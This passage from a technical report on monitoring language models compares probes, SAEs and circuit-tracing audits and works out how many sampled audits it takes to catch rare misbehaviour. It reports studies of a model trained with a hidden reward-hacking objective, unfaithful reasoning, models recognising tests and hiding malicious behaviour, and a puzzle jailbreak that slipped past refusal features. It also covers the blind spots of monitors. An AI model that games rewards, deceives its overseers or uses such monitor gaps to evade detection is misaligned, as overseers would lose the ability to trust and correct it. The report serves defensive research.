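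The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Probes using a single SAE feature did worse. Probes using five to 50 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost accuracy on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team had suspected that its SAEs lacked chat-specific features, so it trained them further on conversations. This improved the SAE probes, but they still did worse than the linear probe.

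Part of the problem is that an SAE loses information. The team found that a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations did slightly worse than one trained on the original activations. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, and all the harmful prompts were instructions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before training its probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's success. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without SAEs, by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

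There is less evidence on misconduct by the model itself. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) builds on SAE-based monitoring to detect reward hacking while a model is still writing, and its signals matched an outside evaluator's verdicts on the outputs. This suggests that activations can be used to detect reward hacking, but an operator would want to know how well a linear probe does on the same responses before running an SAE encoder.

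The preprint *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) compared eight detection methods on six datasets and four models and found a larger gap. The table gives the AUROC for detecting jailbreaks.

| Model | Probe on activations | Probe on SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

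Rahman's explanation is that an SAE learns to rebuild activations as closely as possible, so it concentrates on whatever varies most and discards small differences, including some that separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. This fits the DeepMind team's finding that SAEs lose information. But Rahman's gaps are far larger than those in the other studies, and a score of 0.477 is slightly worse than guessing. The SAE for that model may have been poor, or something in the test may not have suited it, so gaps this large may not occur elsewhere.

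Tillman and Mossing found the opposite. On film reviews, wrong answers to factual questions, and passages containing harassment or violence, they recommend SAE probes over ordinary ones when there is no compute to spare at run time. Their SAE probe takes each feature's highest value across all tokens and uses the roughly 1,000 features that best separate the classes. Computing 1,000 features at one layer would add only 0.04% to the example model's arithmetic, so compute is no reason to avoid the probe once the SAE exists.

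Much of the gain may come from taking the highest value across tokens, which lets a probe find evidence anywhere in a passage. An attention probe can do that without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAE probes looked promising when they could read many tokens, but simpler methods that could do the same performed about as well.

### Are these tests fair to SAEs?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a reply to the DeepMind team that its experiments don't show whether SAEs work, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers. In his view, the experiments tested the hypothesis that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, and that could be false however good the SAE is. He also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability if nobody examines the direction it finds.

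Marks expects interpretability to be most useful for "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". His example is a model that might be giving either the answer it believes or the answer it thinks its human evaluator believes. If the two answers nearly always coincide in the available data, labels can't separate them, and a probe could learn either concept. With SAEs, a person could read descriptions of the features and remove the features that represent the wrong concept.

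A linear probe for deception has the same problem if it has learned to detect the instruction to lie, because a reviewer can't tell that from its weights. With an SAE probe, a reviewer might notice that it relies on features for instructions or role-play, and remove them. The DeepMind team's sparse probes couldn't benefit from this kind of review, because an algorithm chose their features by how well they separated the examples. Marks would accept a test as fair if people chose the features.

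Marks had helped develop a method of this kind, which removes gender-related features from a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies. It needs no examples that separate gender from profession. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks concedes that this makes him less confident that the method would work on harder problems. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up often if developers put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability.

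A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it still counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. For an operator choosing a check to run on all traffic, this is the stronger argument. Marks's point is more relevant to how developers should build and inspect a check than to which one to run.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

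Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses SAE probes in production to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so that it can remove these details before further processing. The published results come from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which Goodfire, the company that sold the technology, wrote with Rakuten staff. Goodfire believes Rakuten was the first business to use SAEs as a safeguard for a language model.

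The probes run on Llama 3.1 8B, a separate model from the one that answers the user. Llama processes each message, and the probes classify every token from its activations at layer 12. The SAE has 32,768 features. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the probes entirely on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese.

The SAE probes had higher recall than the probes on raw activations, including attention probes, and the gap was widest on real messages. They also did better when Goodfire deliberately mislabelled some of the training data. These results conflict with those of Kantamneni and colleagues, who found no advantage in either situation.

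Goodfire suggests several reasons for the result. The change from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the changes in earlier tests, and its SAE has fewer features relative to the width of the model. Its probes judge single tokens, while the others judge whole prompts. Japanese may matter too, because Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support it. The SAE probes had no advantage on English alone. Any of these explanations could be right, but Goodfire has an interest in the result, and outsiders can't repeat the test because Rakuten's data is private.

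In Goodfire's own results, a much smaller text classifier, which Goodfire fine-tuned from DeBERTa for the task, found as many complete items of personal data as the SAE probe. The classifier did better than the probe when finding at least half of an item was enough. Goodfire's case for probes is that an operator can add new ones to the same model without retraining the others.

Goodfire also reports that its probe was 10 times cheaper than using GPT-5 Mini as a text monitor and 500 times cheaper than using Claude Opus 4.1, with similar accuracy. The saving comes from using a small model, so ordinary probes on that model would provide it too. Running a separate model takes much more computation than probing the main model's own activations. On the example service, running an 8-billion-parameter model over every call would add about 87% to the arithmetic, or roughly 30% if it stopped at layer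 12. The SAE encoder would add another 1.5%.

Finding phone numbers is also an easier problem than finding misbehaviour. The evidence is in the text, and anyone can produce realistic examples.

### Explaining calls that a probe has flagged

Rahman proposes using a linear probe on raw activations to flag prompts, then running an SAE on only the flagged ones. A reviewer sees descriptions of the most active features in each flagged prompt. In Rahman's tests, the probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets it hadn't been trained on.

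Running the SAE only on calls that a probe flags avoids most of the computation. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the probe would flag about 10,000 calls a day. Replaying those calls and encoding all 42 layers would take as much arithmetic as serving 12,700 calls, or 0.13% of the day's traffic, compared with 27% for encoding every call.

It is less certain how much the descriptions would help a reviewer. Rahman found a safety-related concept among the ten most active features in 98% of harmful prompts. But nearly all of the 10,000 flagged calls would be harmless, and many of these harmless calls would probably be about security or other sensitive subjects, so the same concepts could easily appear in them too.

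## What does a circuit audit cost, and what can it show that a probe cannot?

A circuit audit tries to find out which of the active features led to the response. Descriptions of the features don't show this. The usual method comes from two papers Anthropic published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small production model.

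### One audit, step by step

The second paper's simplest example is a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku completes with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has just memorised the answer.

**Build a replacement model.** Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Single MLP neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder* to stand in for the MLPs. It works like an SAE, except that it predicts what the MLPs will output instead of rebuilding the vector it reads:

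$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer ℓ, $a^{\ell}$ holds that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU is the threshold rule used in the SAE encoder. The sum lets a feature contribute to its own layer and every later one.

The developer pays to train a transcoder once per model. For Gemma-2-9B, the example model, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features would take 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 3,844 hours on one Nvidia H100. The example service uses that much compute in 37 days. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the training would cost about $11,500.

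The analyst replays the call and computes its features. An encoder with 5 million features needs about twice as much arithmetic as the example model, so the replay and encoding together take about as much compute as serving three calls.

The transcoder predicts the MLPs' outputs imperfectly. When the researchers replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To correct this for a single prompt, they reuse the original attention patterns and add an *error node* wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLPs' output. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

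**Compute the attribution graph.** With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is its weight on the target. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The graph has a node for every active feature, input token, error and likely output token, and an edge for every such contribution.

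Finding all the edges into one node takes one backward pass, which runs through the model in reverse to measure what affected that node. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of 100 active features per token, each of them a node, so a 50-token prompt would need about 5,000 backward passes. If each pass takes as much arithmetic as a forward pass over the same prompt, the graph takes as much as serving 250 of the example service's 1,000-token calls. A graph for one of those calls needs 20 times as many passes, each over 20 times as many tokens, so it takes as much arithmetic as serving 100,000 calls, or 1% of a day's traffic.

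That is still only about an hour on one H100 at half its peak speed. Analysts can shorten this time by computing edges only for the features that most influence the output. Stopping after 5,000 features would take about three minutes.

**Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to keep, the researchers measure how much each node influences the output through every possible path. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, A² gives the strength of two-step paths, A³ that of three-step paths, and so on:

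$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

If "Dallas" supplies half of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", then the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" supplies 20% of that last input. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least total influence. With the default settings, the pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

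The analyst then interprets the pruned graph, which can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. For each feature, the analyst reads samples of text on which it was active and gives it a label, then groups features with similar roles into *supernodes*. In the Dallas graph, one path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with "capital", to "say Austin". Another path runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both reasoning and a shortcut.

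The graph describes the replacement model, so the analyst has to test the interpretation on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in Haiku and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Each test takes little more than another forward pass, but someone has to decide what to test.

| Step | Paid once per model | Compute per 1,000-token case | Human time per case |
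|---|---|---|---|
| Build the replacement model | About 3,844 H100-hours, plus engineering | None | None |
| Run the case | None | About 3 calls' worth | Choosing the case and the output token |
| Compute the graph | None | Up to 100,000 calls' worth | None |
| Prune | None | Little | Little |
| Interpret | Feature descriptions, if stored | None, if done by hand | Hours |
| Test | None | About one call's worth per short test | Designing tests and reading results |

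The compute figures are estimates for Gemma-2-9B.

### How much human time does an explanation take?

When Anthropic announced the method, it said that understanding a circuit took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites the Haiku paper as saying that fully annotating a graph takes one to two hours, though this may leave out some of the testing. Anthropic said the method would need to improve before it could handle reasoning thousands of words long.

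Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt takes three hours, including the failures, each satisfying explanation takes 12 hours on average. They warn that even the successes reveal only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Each graph also explains only one output token, so an auditor has to choose which token to trace. In the Dallas example, the obvious choice is "Austin". A 500-token reply that contains a subtle lie has 500 candidates, and the decision to lie may have come before the first one.

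A probe might flag 10,000 harmless calls each day on the example service. Auditing one token from each call, at three hours per token, would take 30,000 hours, so an operator could audit only a few of them.

### What automation has changed

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public library for making these graphs. The library, *circuit-tracer*, works with open models that already have trained transcoders, so its users can skip training them, which is the largest one-off cost. It also computes the graph and runs the interventions, but interpretation remained the slow step.

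Patel and colleagues automated that step with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. For each feature in a pruned graph, GPT-5 mini reads five texts that activated the feature and writes a description. It then sorts the descriptions into supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features, and finally merges groups or drops irrelevant ones.

This costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585. Neither figure includes computing the graph. An operator could reduce the cost further by storing the descriptions, because they don't depend on the prompt.

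The researchers compared the results with human annotations of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read the description of a supernode and had to pick its one member from ten features. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 81% of the time with the groups GPT-5 mini made from only the top 50 features. In a second test, which used passages of text instead of feature descriptions, the success rate was about 82% for both. These tests show that the groups are coherent and well described, but a coherent group can still play a different role in the model than its description suggests.

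The researchers also ran 100 questions like the Dallas one. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it overlooked features that were in the graph. This is a good result, but the problem was easy because the researchers knew what the intermediate step should be, which a real auditor wouldn't. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture how the model worked.

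A third experiment was closer to an open-ended audit. The pipeline annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, which would cost about $50 at the lower price. A larger model, GPT-5.4, rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers reviewed the top ten by hand. They found two of the ten interesting, and neither involved misbehaviour. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "North" with "Fork", although the sentence hadn't mentioned water.

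Patel and colleagues worked only with Gemma-2-2B, which is far smaller than the models companies sell. Their method can annotate thousands of graphs with few resources, but they didn't measure how often it misses something important.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process. It traces the model's own MLP neurons, so no transcoder has to be trained. It groups neurons by the input tokens they depend on and the outputs they promote across a set of related prompts. One language model then proposes descriptions of each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from each description alone. ADAG keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

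On the Dallas circuit, a language model's descriptions predicted how the groups depended on the input about as well as a human expert's did, and better predicted how they affected the output. However, ADAG works best with many variants of a prompt, and an operator investigating an incident may have only one. The operator can create variants, but they may not all trigger the same behaviour.

Long calls remain difficult to trace. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies tracing only to selected tokens in a model's reasoning and combines the results into one graph per sentence. This reduces the amount of tracing but relies on choosing the right tokens.

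### Cheaper ways to read a single call

Several methods turn activations directly into words. They cost much less than producing a full causal diagram and may be enough for an investigator to decide whether a call deserves an audit.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the *Jacobian lens*. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation would affect the model's final-layer vectors, then average the result over 1,000 prompts:

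$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. Reading an activation means multiplying it by $J_\ell$, then applying the step the model normally uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the activation generally inclines the model to say, rather than how the model uses it in one context.

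On the example model, $J_\ell$ is a 3,584 by 3,584 table of numbers, and the tables for all 42 layers would fill about 1.1 gigabytes. Computing them directly requires 3,584 backward passes per prompt. With 1,000-token prompts, this would take about a third as much arithmetic as processing a day's traffic, or 1% as much as training the transcoder.

Reading one layer of a call would add about 10% to the call's arithmetic, nearly all of it from scoring the model's roughly 256,000 possible tokens. Reading all 42 layers would take about as much arithmetic as serving four more calls. It would also produce 42,000 lists of words for a 1,000-token call, so a reviewer would need to search the lists for particular words or have a language model summarise them.

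An operator that already knows which word to look for can avoid most of this. The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in activation space. Apart from a normalisation step, scoring an activation against the direction for "secretly" is the same calculation as running a linear probe, and takes the same compute. Unlike an ordinary probe, it needs no labelled examples. The operator would still need to measure how many harmless calls this flags, since the word may also come up when someone is planning a surprise party.

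The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A word on the list shows what the model is disposed to say, which isn't necessarily what caused its answer.

Another approach is to train a language model to explain activations. Arora and colleagues mention two examples, predictive concept decoders and activation oracles. An activation oracle takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Training the explainer is the main one-off cost. If the explainer were as large as the example model, and each question and answer totaled 200 tokens, one question would take a fifth as much compute as serving a call. Asking separately about every token in a 1,000-token call would take as much compute as serving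 200 calls.

That is much cheaper than hours of an analyst's time, but the explainer is also a model whose reasoning nobody has traced. It could give a plausible but wrong answer based on the topic of the conversation, as a probe might, and its fluent wording could make the mistake harder to notice.

### What audits have found

Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to check whether Haiku's written reasoning was honest. They gave it a problem that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The circuit graph showed that it had worked backwards from 4, with features for "4" and "divide by 5" leading to 0.8. Suppressing those features moved its answer for the cosine away from 0.8.

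Anyone able to rerun the prompt could have seen from the text alone that the answer followed the hint. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. The graph also showed how Haiku produced the false intermediate step, which is evidence that the written calculation wasn't the real one.

A jailbreak that concealed the word "bomb" in a puzzle gave a result more relevant to monitoring. When Haiku had put the word together, two features associated with harmful requests or refusals were only about 30% and 10% as active as they were on an openly worded request. The features for making a bomb became strong only after Haiku had begun to write the answer. Activating one of these features earlier could make Haiku refuse immediately. A probe that followed the response would have had a better chance of catching this attack than one that read only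 the prompt, which might well have missed it.

The most thorough investigation examined a model with a hidden objective. Sam Marks and colleagues had trained it to exploit flaws in *reward models*, which score responses during training. Its training data described a fictional study of these flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers rewarded the model for exploiting some of the flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then began to exploit others it had not been rewarded for exploiting, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem.

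In 2025, Marks and colleagues used the model in an *auditing game*, in which four teams tried to find out what was wrong with it without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all identified the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

The successful teams used SAEs, but they also tried adversarial prompts and searched the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws. A team with the training data but no access to activations might have succeeded too. The comparison supports giving auditors more than chat access, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weights rather than the data.

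Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model with a transcoder of 10 million features. One feature represented the flaws in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they removed the conversational format. The objective seemed to have become part of how the model behaves as an assistant.

The researchers then suppressed this feature and several related ones. The probability of the model beginning its extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. In another test, the model answered a question about law schools and then urged the user either to call the emergency services if they saw a crime (42% of responses) or to vote (56%). Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

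A person reading transcripts could have noticed all of these habits. The audit showed that they had a common cause, which the text alone couldn't establish. It also showed that this cause didn't fully explain the model's habit of recommending chocolate, which depended mostly on other features active whenever the conversation turned to recipes.

The feature would be useless as an alarm on individual calls, because it would flag every conversation. It reveals a property of the whole model, so an auditor can learn about it from a handful of calls. A misuse attempt leaves evidence only in the call where it happens, so an auditor who samples other calls will miss it. However, the researchers already knew the objective when they looked for the feature, and identifying an unknown objective would be harder.

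The Jacobian lens produced similar findings at much lower cost. On the same kind of reward-seeking model, it returned "reward" and "bias", and on a model trained to write malicious code, it returned "secretly" and "trick". In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the output didn't express those ideas.

Words such as "fake" and "fictional" also appeared when a model seemed to recognise that it was in a test. Removing the corresponding representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Text monitors would have trouble finding this, because the transcript before the removal may contain neither the suspicion nor the misbehaviour. But removing part of a model's activations puts it in an unnatural state, so the result shows what the model can do without the suspicion and is weaker evidence of what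 it would do in ordinary use.

### When the explanation is incomplete or wrong

Circuit tracing treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't explain why the model moved information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The resulting graph showed that the model answered "B" because features marked B as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. They found many cases where this gap made the graph essentially useless.

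Error nodes can also hide the part of the computation that explains the model's behavior. In one test, researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious problem for monitoring because disguised requests are among the calls an operator would most want to audit.

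The graphs also include only active features by default. If a model misbehaves because something has switched off its tendency to refuse, the refusal features won't appear. A graph with no suspicious path is therefore weak evidence that a call was harmless.

Intervention tests check whether the paths in the graph exist in the real model. Ameisen and colleagues switched features off and compared the effects on other features with the strengths the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made identical changes in the replacement model and the original. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over the following layers.

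Some of these tests are weaker than they look, because the usual method holds the altered activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that any effects before that layer agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

ADAG's investigation of a jailbreak shows why such tests matter. A user in a hurry asks Llama 3.1 8B about five leftover pills, and the model sometimes recommends taking them all at once. ADAG sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups. Arora and colleagues switched each group off, then doubled its activation, and generated 50 responses each time, or 2,000 in total. For five of the groups, the table gives the share of responses that contained harmful advice, which was 28% when no group was changed.

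| ADAG's label for the group | Neurons | Switched off | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

Removing the first group makes the model give far more harmful advice, which is consistent with the group's label. The second group responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint, which few people would have thought to train a probe to detect. Doubling the second group has a similar effect to removing the first.

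The last two labels are misleading. Switching off "medication safety deflection" should have made the model less safe, but it stopped the harmful advice completely. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the harmful advice. An analyst who trusted the labels would have suppressed the wrong neurons and discovered the mistake only by rerunning the model.

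## How many sampled audits does it take to find a rare misbehaviour?

Suppose an operator picks calls at random and audits them one by one. An audit finds misbehaviour only if the call is bad, which has probability p (the base rate), and the auditor recognises it, which has probability r (the audit's recall). Each audit therefore comes up empty with probability 1 − pr, and the chance that at least one of n audits finds a bad call is

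$$P=1-(1-pr)^n\approx 1-e^{-npr}$$

P reaches 95% when npr equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, so the operator needs about 3/(pr) audits. Reaching 50% takes about 0.7/(pr) audits, and reaching 99% takes about 4.6/(pr).

On the example service, one call in a million is bad, so even perfect audits (r = 1) would have to cover 3 million random calls, nearly a third of a day's traffic. If the audits detected only a quarter of bad calls, they would have to cover 12 million. At three hours per circuit audit, 3 million audits would take 9 million hours, or about 5,000 people working for a year. Reading the 3 million calls instead, at one minute each, would take 50,000 hours.

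### Sampling from the calls a probe has flagged

Suppose a probe with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate runs on every call. It flags about 100,000 calls a day, of which eight, or one in 12,500, are bad. Auditors would need to check about 37,000 randomly chosen flagged calls to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one.

This is 80 times fewer audits than before. The reduction equals the probe's recall divided by the share of traffic it flags (0.8 / 0.01). False positives matter more here than missed calls, because halving the false positive rate would halve the number of audits, while raising recall to 100% would reduce it by only a fifth.

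The operator can reduce the number of audits further by auditing the highest scores first, but the reduction depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of harmless and bad calls follow two bell curves of equal width. With a recall of 80% at a 1% false positive rate, the curves' averages are 3.17 standard deviations apart. The day's 1,100 highest scores would then include three bad calls on average, which gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

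| Calls audited | Audits for a 95% chance | At one minute each | At three hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random calls | 3 million | 50,000 hours | 9 million hours |
| Random flagged calls | 37,000 | 620 hours | 110,000 hours |
| Highest scores of one day, assuming bell curves | 1,100 | 18 hours | 3,300 hours |

On the same assumption, an operator who audited only the ten highest-scoring calls each day would need about 55 audits over five or six days. That estimate is probably too low, because it depends on the scores of the strangest one in a million harmless calls, and real traffic includes harmless calls that look just like attacks. If the probe scored 1,000 legitimate security calls a day exactly as it scores real attacks, at most about one in 100 of the top calls would be bad, and the operator would need at least 300 audits.

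The highest-scoring calls may also mostly be the same plainly worded kind of attack, so an operator that wants to find other kinds has to audit some lower-scoring calls too.

### Why some audits must go to unflagged calls

The probe in this example misses two bad calls a day. Auditing flagged calls can't find them, because they are among the 9.9 million unflagged calls. A 95% chance of finding one takes about 15 million audits of unflagged calls. A more accurate probe would miss fewer bad calls, so finding one would take even more audits.

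To estimate the miss rate, an operator has to sample both groups. If it audits $n_1$ of the $N_1$ flagged calls and finds $k_1$ bad ones, and audits $n_0$ of the $N_0$ unflagged calls and finds $k_0$, then

$$\text{estimated miss rate}=\frac{N_0k_0/n_0}{N_1k_1/n_1+N_0k_0/n_0}$$

Suppose auditors check 37,500 flagged calls and find three bad ones, which suggests eight in the whole group. They also check 30,000 unflagged calls and find none, so they estimate zero missed calls a day. Finding one would have raised the estimate to 330. A sample of this size can't produce an estimate near the true figure of two.

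Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same problem in searches for legal documents. In his example, a search returns 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 others among the 100,000 it doesn't return, so its true recall is 25%. When reviewers check 100 documents from each group, the recall estimates average 31%. About one sample in 20 from the second group would contain no relevant documents, which gives an estimate of 100%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own searches a reason to keep their samples small.

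The remedy is to report an interval. When n audits find nothing, rearranging the formula for P shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate of calls the auditor would recognise as bad is below 3/n. For the 30,000 clean audits, that limit is one in 10,000, which still allows 990 missed bad calls a day. If we take the flagged group's eight bad calls as given, the probe's miss rate could be anything from 0% to 99%. Showing that it was no higher than 50% would take 3.7 million audits of unflagged calls that found no bad calls.

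The figure of eight is also uncertain because it comes from three finds. The true number could easily be two or 20. Webber recommends a method that accounts for both sources of error. It generates many plausible numbers of bad items for each group, given what the reviewers found, calculates recall for each pair of numbers, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

### Splitting the unflagged calls into groups

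An operator may be able to get more from its audits by *stratified sampling*. It divides the unflagged calls into groups, or strata, by how suspicious they look, samples each group separately, and weights the results by the size of the group:

$$\hat p=\sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested sampled audits on a simple keyword filter for toxic news comments. The filter classified almost 95% of comments correctly but removed only a third of the toxic ones. Of the comments it left up, 4.1% were toxic, and measuring that rate to within 20% took 2,247 labels with random sampling.

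The researchers then trained a classifier to score the remaining comments and divided them into eight equal groups by score. They labelled 50 comments from each group to see where toxic and harmless comments were most mixed, and gave those groups more of the remaining labels. This reduced the total number of labels to about 940. A poor classifier would save fewer labels but wouldn't bias the estimate, because people still label the sample and each group counts in proportion to its size.

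The example service's missed calls are about 200,000 times rarer than those toxic comments, so 50 labels from each group would almost certainly all be clean and give no guidance. The operator could use the probe's scores instead. If the scores follow the bell curves, an average of 1.7 of the two missed calls are among the 900,000 unflagged calls with the highest scores. Finding one there would take about 1.6 million audits instead of 15 million.

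That depends on the probe giving its missed calls fairly high scores. There is no particular reason to expect a probe trained on cyberattacks to do so for sabotage by the model. If the operator divides 30,000 audits equally between the 900,000 higher-scoring calls and the other 9 million, and finds nothing, there could still be as many as 1,800 missed calls a day. That limit is higher than the 990 from a simple random sample, because the larger group got only half the audits.

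A reasonable compromise is to choose most audits based on suspicion and the rest at random. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes something similar for checking whether people still understand the work of AI research systems. Auditors would choose most of their targets freely, within a budget, but would select the rest by random or stratified sampling so that the results could show trends.

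### Are bad calls independent?

Bad calls often come in bursts, for instance when one user tries the same attack many times. The formula still holds if the operator samples at random from all the traffic, because then only the share of bad calls matters. The bursts do matter if the sample is drawn from only part of the traffic.

Suppose one user sends 300 bad calls on one day of a 30-day month and nobody sends any on the other days. The average is still ten a day. An operator that audits 3 million calls on one randomly chosen day has about a 3% chance of finding any of them. Auditing 100,000 calls on each of the 30 days takes the same number of audits and raises the chance to 95%.

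Bursts can also help, because once an audit finds a bad call, checking other calls from the same account is much more likely than another random sample to turn up more bad calls. The operator has to leave those follow-up audits out of its estimate of the base rate, or the estimate will be far too high.

Tests before release have a similar problem with prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each prompt was to produce a bad output and found that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 produces a bad output 10% of the time and the others never do, which again makes one output in a million bad. A developer who ran 1,000 random prompts 3,000 times each would collect 3 million outputs but have only a 1% chance of including a dangerous prompt.

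The auditor's mistakes may not be independent either, because it may consistently miss some kinds of attack. The formula assumes it has the same independent chance of recognising each bad call it audits, so even a weak auditor eventually finds one if it audits enough calls. Suppose an auditor always recognises half the kinds of attack in a test set and never recognises the others. If the set has equal numbers of each kind, the auditor's recall is 50%, and the formula gives 6 million random audits for a 95% chance of finding a bad call on the example service. But if every bad call on the service is of a kind it can't recognise, it won't find one however many calls it audits.

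### Estimating how common a behaviour is

Finding one bad call shows that a behaviour exists, but measuring its frequency takes many more audits. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of one in 1,000 to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes 95,941 random labels. For rare events with rate p, the number is about 96/p, or 32 times the number needed to find a single case with the same confidence. On the example service, that is 96 million perfect audits.

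Sampling works in published studies of real traffic because the behaviour they study is more common and they use models as auditors. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%).

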